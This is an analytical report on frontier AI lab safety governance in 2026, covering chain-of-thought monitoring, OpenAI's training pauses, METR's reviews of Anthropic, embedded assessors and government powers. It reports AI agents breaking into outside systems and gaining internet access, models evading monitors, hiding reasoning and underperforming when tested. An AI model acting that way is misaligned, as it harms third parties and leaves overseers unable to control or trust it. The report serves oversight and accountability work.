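Pachocki says it is hard to predict how a model will behave in situations its training didn't cover. OpenAI can reward good behaviour during training, but that behaviour may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. It can also train a model on text that encourages good values, but later training on very hard tasks may teach the model to reason its way around those values. Pachocki doesn't expect a good theory of how models behave in new situations soon. Until there is one, he argues, being able to check whether alignment methods work may matter even more than the methods themselves.

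OpenAI's main check is to read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. During training it rewards the results of the reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. The model then has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki gives three reasons why this check is becoming less reliable:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so training may also affect the reasoning.
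- Models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.
- Models can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

Astra's reported design may add to the last problem. According to Fortune (2026), outside experts were alarmed by reports that it uses "recurrent depth", which runs the same layers of the network repeatedly and can allow more reasoning that nobody can read. One expert called this "potentially reckless" and noted that reading models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

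Pachocki concludes that labs should scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. His argument is persuasive partly because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest and rests on weaknesses that OpenAI found in its own models. But he doesn't say how much confidence is enough. A regulator could ask OpenAI to set a figure before each large training run, such as the share of simulated sabotage attempts that its monitors must catch.

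### Whether the case for continuing is circular

Pachocki still wants to build more capable models, partly to defend against other people's AI and partly for alignment research. An automated researcher could work on alignment, and past safety methods have come from general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only after labs built reasoning models.

The argument that labs should build stronger AI for defence is circular if it applies to every lab, because labs would be protecting people from the stronger AI that they themselves are building. It isn't circular for a single lab whose rivals will continue regardless, but it also gives all labs a reason to slow down together, as Pachocki himself recommends. He adds that there is a narrow window for using the best available models to secure critical systems, which is a reason to deploy existing models rather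 than train much stronger ones.

The argument from alignment research has a different problem. OpenAI would rely on an automated researcher to solve alignment, but it would need to trust the researcher's work before alignment was solved. A misaligned system could produce subtly bad safety research, and monitoring its reasoning is one of the main ways to catch this.

OpenAI could try to avoid the circle by using a model that people can still monitor to develop better checks, applying those checks to a slightly stronger model, and repeating the process. This could work for research that people can verify with small experiments. It is riskier for questions such as whether a model will keep its values when nobody is watching, because experiments may not reveal the answer. Automated researchers may also become good at making AI more capable before they become good at making it safe, because current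 methods improve easily measured skills fastest.

OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement safely. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it also says nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version until it is safe. OpenAI hasn't said what evidence would satisfy that condition.

### How OpenAI paused training

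OpenAI's pause in July and August is the best-documented case of a lab applying safety conditions to its own training. It followed the Hugging Face incident, in which agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

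On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Some other research continued, and most of the Astra-class experiments up to 6 August tested the new safety and security measures.

The restrictions tightened again on 7 August because Astra might be rated Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards in smaller runs.

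OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping individual runs. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run (Forlini, 2026). A run could therefore continue for up to an hour after the activity is detected.

Despite the new controls, a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to notice the problem and give the order.

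OpenAI accepted delays and costs for safety in these cases, but its framework prompted only the August restrictions. The July pause and the September halt followed incidents, and OpenAI itself decided when to end each one. It released Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after the July shutdown.

### Where Astra's compute went

In the week after the 7 August restrictions, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI didn't give Astra's share of the total, but these figures imply it was about a quarter before the fall.

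If Astra's share was *a*, the fall was 0.592*a* and the rise was 0.172(1 − *a*). Setting the rise equal to 85% of the fall gives:

0.172(1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592*a*

so *a* is about 0.255. Out of every 100 units of computing power, the change was:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra-class work was about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%. It would have fallen by 15% if the freed chips had stayed idle.

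A rule aimed at one model can therefore contain that model without slowing the lab much. If the danger is Astra's hacking ability, moving researchers to weaker models is a good result. But if the aim is to slow progress towards an automated researcher, the rule may achieve little, because researchers can develop methods on other models and apply them to Astra later. To slow that progress, a regulator could limit total training compute, or require the lab to use the freed chips for safety work or to serve customers.

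The figures cover one week and only some kinds of training, and Astra's share had probably already fallen after the July shutdown. They also don't show how much of the extra work on other models was safety research. Even so, they suggest that pausing one model sets a lab back less than it appears to, because most of the chips stay useful. That gives a lab a weaker excuse for refusing to pause.

### Who can order a halt

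Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit the action in time. Those people must also answer for failing to do so. The paper poses three questions for every lab:

- Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

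A good answer needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stopping procedure that someone has used or tested under independent observation.

OpenAI does best on the last requirement, because it has stopped training more than once. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a suspicious run without waiting for the board. It is less clear who decides when to restart or who could stop a whole line of research. OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A director should find out whether that committee can stop a training run as well as a release.

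The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If their decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve it. Anthropic has not promised to pause in a close race and would probably use that argument in one, so this approval requirement may be its most important remaining internal check. But the two executives approve the risk report first and can influence how much it relies on that argument.

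The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, so it could probably replace a chief executive who refused to halt. However, thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees support them, so a halt that both groups opposed might not last. The founders' 50.1% of the votes also has a safety advantage, because they could support a costly pause even if every other shareholder objected. Anthropic has already delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but it told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

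Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee, so outsiders can't tell whom to hold responsible, even if its process is good.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publishing names doesn't give anyone the power to overrule a chief executive, and see it as a first step towards contracts and laws that would. They also suggest that labs publish how long they take to build a system and how long to check it. Anthropic can go six months between full risk reports, although it must report sooner on an internal model that poses significantly greater risks. At the rate METR has recently measured, the length of task that models can complete would more than triple in six months.

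The paper's most useful measure is the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them, because a lab where staff can really say no should change its plans well before anyone has to stop a run. Directors could also test the power to stop a run by having an on-call employee halt a frontier run without warning, then recording how long it takes and who tries to reverse the order.

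## Checking a lab's safety claims from outside

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can check those decisions using reviews by independent evaluators, ratings of the labs' published rules, and testimony from staff. Much of this evidence depends on what the labs choose to reveal.

### How to read an outside review

An evaluator who agrees that a lab's models are safe may have spent months inside the company or may only have read its report. To tell how much a review is worth:

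1. Find the exact claim, including which models and dates it covers.
2. Find out what the evaluator could see, and whom they could question.
3. Find out what the lab removed, both from the review and from its own report.
4. Separate the evaluator's conclusion from the reasons for it.
5. Ask whether the method would have found a problem if there was one.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is a good test of these steps, because its conclusion is much more reassuring than its reasons.

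In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic assesses the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document. Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment it hasn't noticed is very unlikely. It claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment in every setting.

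In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning, but could not check whether its staff had overlooked something in the underlying data.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. However, a reader who checked only for censorship of the review would miss that Anthropic had redacted its own report before publishing it. Some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

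METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

That last doubt makes the conclusion much less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a review reports "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If the method misses 70% of high-risk cases, a "low" result reduces the regulator's estimate only to about 8%. If it misses just 10% of them, the estimate falls to about 1%.

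### Finding out whether a method works

Evaluators can estimate how much a method misses by testing it on problems they already know about. METR's list of its own work includes two such exercises. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which is stronger evidence about the monitors than any number of months in which they flagged nothing.

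Preparing for an outside check exposed a gap in Anthropic's search for past incidents before the evaluators had read anything. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

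Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as severe. The wider search evidently can detect this kind of problem. But all four incidents came from tests built by the same partner, with the same faulty internet connection, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would catch a model quietly sabotaging research.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge both the evaluators and the labs. Even a claim that sounds exact may mean little. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic acknowledges "safer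 than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on tests somebody built.

### Why limited capability is a temporary reassurance

A simple way to estimate the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is to multiply three probabilities: that the model has dangerous aims, that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the safeguards fail. If the model is too weak, the risk is small even when the other two probabilities are worryingly high.

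Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that it is capable enough to carry them out, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 5% with nothing else changed. To bring it back to 0.1%, the lab would have to cut the combined chance of dangerous aims and failed safeguards from 10% to 0.2%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how much more reliable alignment and safeguards must become when a lab can no longer count on its models being too weak to do harm.

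The other probabilities may also change. A more capable model may be better at evading monitors, as OpenAI's tests of Astra suggested, or at recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. Anthropic acknowledges that its report may have missed hidden abilities and underestimated the model's awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's tests are also becoming less informative. According to the commentary on its risk report, its best task-based tests for automating research had become saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to measure further improvement. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low,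 but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR published its misalignment review on 20 October, about three months after the period it covered. On METR's recent trend, models' time horizons almost double in that time. A director who relies on the argument that models' limited capability keeps them safe should therefore ask for a new assessment before each large increase in capability, and ask which argument will replace this one when it fails.

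### What evaluators can see and publish

The October review was published under the old access terms. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was giving METR much deeper access as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors.

The main sources for the terms at Anthropic are CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The most detailed terms available for OpenAI are Apollo's, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

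| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Agreed questions; for Apollo, also agreed models and periods |
| People and time | Six staff, ongoing | Apollo: six staff for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo meets employees whom OpenAI selects, but can suggest names |
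| Publication | No approval needed | Assessors publish their own conclusions |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and some model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay | Redaction is the only restriction CNA reports | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto | None | None over conclusions, but OpenAI can decline to confirm what employees said |
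| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none; ask the others |

The most important difference is probably in scope. METR's team at Anthropic can follow up anything strange it notices, while Apollo can investigate only within the claims it agreed with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

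Apollo's rule on conversations could also keep a lot of information from readers. If an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Apollo can publish that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits essential. These refusals are worth looking for first because they show where evidence is missing.

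OpenAI's arrangement has some advantages, because a narrow question is easier to answer properly and four groups with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

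Even so, thezvi argues this falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI calls it a first phase, so a fair judgment depends on whether the next agreements drop the limits on scope.

Anthropic's terms also vary by evaluator. METR is the only evaluator in its top tier. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, so "independently evaluated" can mean very different things in different Anthropic announcements.

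### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, since it takes no payment from labs and in August reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that labs give METR access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research. A lab could make METR's work harder by withdrawing them, so METR isn't fully independent operationally.

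SE Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unequivocal no. Gyges cites METR's small staff, its social ties to employees of AI companies, and a shared research centre where some lab staff also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes two more potential conflicts of interest. One co-author of METR's November study of Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives such an offer to step aside. Cotra's marriage to Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, would be a conflict if Cotra worked on METR's assessments of OpenAI.

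None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and its criticisms of Anthropic's reports suggest otherwise. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and most of those people know one another. The objection that METR lacks power is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority. METR can publish a warning, but it can't order Anthropic to stop, and Anthropic can end its access. The White House Accord's promise of outside evaluation is also voluntary.

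Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk assessments after Gyges wrote, and that change answers part of the criticism. The new terms won't be seriously tested until METR wants to publish something that would delay a profitable model.

### Ratings of documents

Outsiders can compare the safety frameworks that labs publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

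The labs' scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A lab that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the labs could improve a lot just by adopting one another's practices. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, set a capability level at which they would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more than frameworks. In its December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including governance, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. These grades are a year old, so a later edition, if there is one, would be a better basis for comparing companies.

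Both ratings depend on which criteria the raters chose and how they weighted them. A score of 35% doesn't mean a company is 35% safe, and a small gap between two companies may only reflect the weighting. The Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. Its experts may still grade fairly, but the evidence for each grade is worth checking.

The bigger problem is that a document records what a lab says it will do. Two months after the December ratings, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safety procedures fell behind. Anyone who had trusted that promise because it scored well would have been wrong about what Anthropic would do. Relying on a document can also lead readers to expect too little of a lab. OpenAI paused in July even though its framework had not prompted it to.

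Companies can also publish more than one set of rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic has a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. Rating a lab's conduct would require comparing each written rule with a record of what the lab did when the rule applied, including how often it made an exception. Embedded assessors could compile that record, which outsiders mostly can't do.

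### What staff say

Some former employees know how the labs behave when a rule becomes inconvenient. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned a few weeks later.

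Robinson's testimony is especially useful because Robinson was the lead writer of Astra's safety report. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes Robinson as writing that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", and that the problem lies in their culture more than in any particular rule. According to thezvi, Robinson isn't mainly worried about extinction, so a reader can take the warning about OpenAI's culture seriously without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

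OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Its pauses in July and September support the second claim, but a company with a poor safety culture could also pause after something went wrong. California has since sued OpenAI and makes a similar allegation about its culture, ITPro reports. The case could help settle whether the allegation is true if the court makes OpenAI hand over internal documents.

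Anthropic's clearest answer to its critics is Amodei's reply to Calvin. Amodei argues that Anthropic has made expensive choices for safety, such as waiting until June for the general release of Mythos-class models it had in February. He accepts that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. Outsiders can check the delay, but they can learn little from it about how Anthropic uses such models internally.

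Some people who remain at the labs are also worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models low-risk but personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade. These judgements are compatible because the extinction estimate is about what the labs may build next. They are also consistent with METR's finding that present safety comes mostly from the models' limited capabilities.

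### How much weight insiders deserve

Insiders are most reliable about what they have seen. Robinson would know whether managers cut a warning from a safety report or rushed a test. Hubinger knows how well Anthropic's alignment methods work on its newest models. But neither has seen a superintelligence. A forecast of extinction depends on assumptions about future models, governments and competitors, and outsiders can examine those assumptions just as well.

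Insiders' accounts can overstate or understate how worried a lab's staff are. Journalists are more likely to hear from people alarmed enough to resign than from satisfied colleagues, who have little reason to call. But people who expected to be alarmed may never have joined, and worried employees may keep quiet to protect their careers. Some departures also aren't protests. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that Robinson resigned.

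Money can also influence what employees say about safety, especially at a company that has just sold shares to the public. An employee with a large shareholding has a reason to play down danger, so a warning from one deserves extra weight. Critics who leave may gain an audience or a new job, but they usually give up a very good salary. Their motives matter less if they can cite a document, a date or a decision that someone else can check.

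On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strong. Safety researchers can make a lab look more responsible than it is, and their work may help it release stronger models sooner. Someone who leaves can speak more freely and work for a regulator or evaluator, both of which need people who know how the labs operate.

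The case for staying at a lab is that much of the important work can only happen inside. Someone has to build the monitors, notice when they fail and tell an embedded assessor where to look. If the most careful people leave, the lab will probably carry on with less careful ones. Amodei similarly argues that a lab has more influence over the industry's standards when it is at the frontier, but that argument also justifies almost anything that keeps Anthropic there.

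Christiano is a good example of someone who warns publicly and stays involved. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano thinks the labs should probably slow down now, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety. That committee may have more influence over a dangerous training run than any former employee.

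Staying at a lab is worthwhile for safety staff only if it changes something. They could decide in advance what would make them leave, such as a manager overruling them on a serious risk or removing a finding from a public report. Without such a limit, they can easily accept each compromise because the next decision seems more important. Staff can also act together without resigning, as some did by signing a petition for slower development.

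Outsiders would learn more from an anonymous survey than from a few resignations. An embedded assessor could ask every safety researcher at a lab whether they had seen managers override a safety objection in the past six months, then publish the number who answered and the number who said yes. METR could probably do this at Anthropic, but at OpenAI, Apollo might need the company to confirm the results before publishing them.

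## What governments can require, delay or stop

Only a government can force a lab to act on an evaluator's warning. In the United States, states require labs to report some risks, and the federal government held up two releases in 2026. No US law written for AI lets an agency stop a lab from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The powers to see what a lab is doing, test its models, delay or prohibit a release, and punish the lab afterwards each have a different legal basis.

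### The power to see

California, New York and the European Union have most of the power to demand information. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large labs to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later.

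| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers the duties | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | The same | More than 10^25 operations |
| Status | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
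| Internal use | Risk summaries for the state, normally every three months | Risk summaries for the state | Mostly outside the rules until the model is on the EU market |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in less than eight minutes, and 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. California's fines alone are therefore unlikely to change a lab's plans. SB 53 is more useful for the records it creates, which a court or another regulator could compare with what the lab did.

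Incident reporting requirements have a large gap. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without injuring anyone, so only the deception category could apply. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the state laws don't cover the break-in, and that the White House's review framework has no process for public incident reports either.

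In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to use federal funding to pressure states. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that the laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### The power to test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal government's main civilian tester of AI models. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments when the article was published, but it has no permanent legal standing and the agreements are voluntary.

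Trump added a second voluntary process on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

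Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might never qualify.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. Officials showed it to selected companies without letting them photograph it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

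The framework is unusual because its limit on employees could interrupt a lab's internal use of a model. But officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. A lab could therefore use a model for research for months before submitting it, and would have a reason to wait because submission would restrict its own researchers.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter asking Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The letter's 28 signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but argued that a rulebook known only to the largest companies could entrench them and leave Congress to legislate without it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that small companies working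 with open weights don't know whether they can submit a model, and fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because a lab could train a model to do well on a published test and an attacker could learn from it what the government can't detect. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the definitions, the deadlines and the names of the officials who decide. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

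The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it if the provider's information is inadequate or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU.

### The power to delay

The federal government delayed Anthropic's models with a power Congress designed for exports. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to them. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Axios reported that the company that raised the alarm was Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of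 Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

The order covered foreign people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

Lutnick reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange.

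OpenAI delayed the wider launch of GPT-5.6 without being ordered to. On 26 June, at the government's request, it launched the model only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the review framework is now "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI may also have thought the request was reasonable. The episode shows that the government can delay a release without using a formal power, and a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court.

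Local governments can delay data centres by refusing permits, but this doesn't affect what a lab does with chips it already has.

### The power to prohibit

Only the EU has an explicit power to take a dangerous general-purpose model off the market. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, but only within the EU.

The US executive branch has no equivalent. Trump's June order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, and Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute. The Commerce Department's export controls came closest to a ban, but they may not survive a serious legal challenge.

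Commerce relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It applied that rule to every foreigner. It also had to treat a customer's access to a model as an "export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch, because a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software wasn't an export. Congress is considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that Commerce may not already have that power.

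The export rules don't treat giving a foreigner ordinary software inside the United States as an export, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it. This weakens a reply Commerce could make, that access to a model gives away the technology because a foreign company can copy the model's abilities through distillation. Such copying is a real risk, and Anthropic has complained about it.

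The Commerce Department's power is firmest over some of the people who build the model and least certain over customers, because a foreign employee who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology. Even so, an order based on that power would leave American employees and the lab's AI agents free to continue.

The process had few safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). In a letter to the Commerce Department (2026), Representative Liccardo wrote that the order looked like a significant new use of export powers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order "standardless" and noted that it came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls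 a week later, so the case may end without deciding whether the order was lawful.

### The power to punish

The White House Accord is the most prominent US statement of what labs should do about safety, and it has no penalties. It describes four layers of control for each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
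2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The first layer covers training, so the Accord covers more of a lab's work than a rule about public releases would. But it names no auditors, sets no standard for their audits and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Business Standard adds that it specifies no common testing method. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that companies should police themselves.

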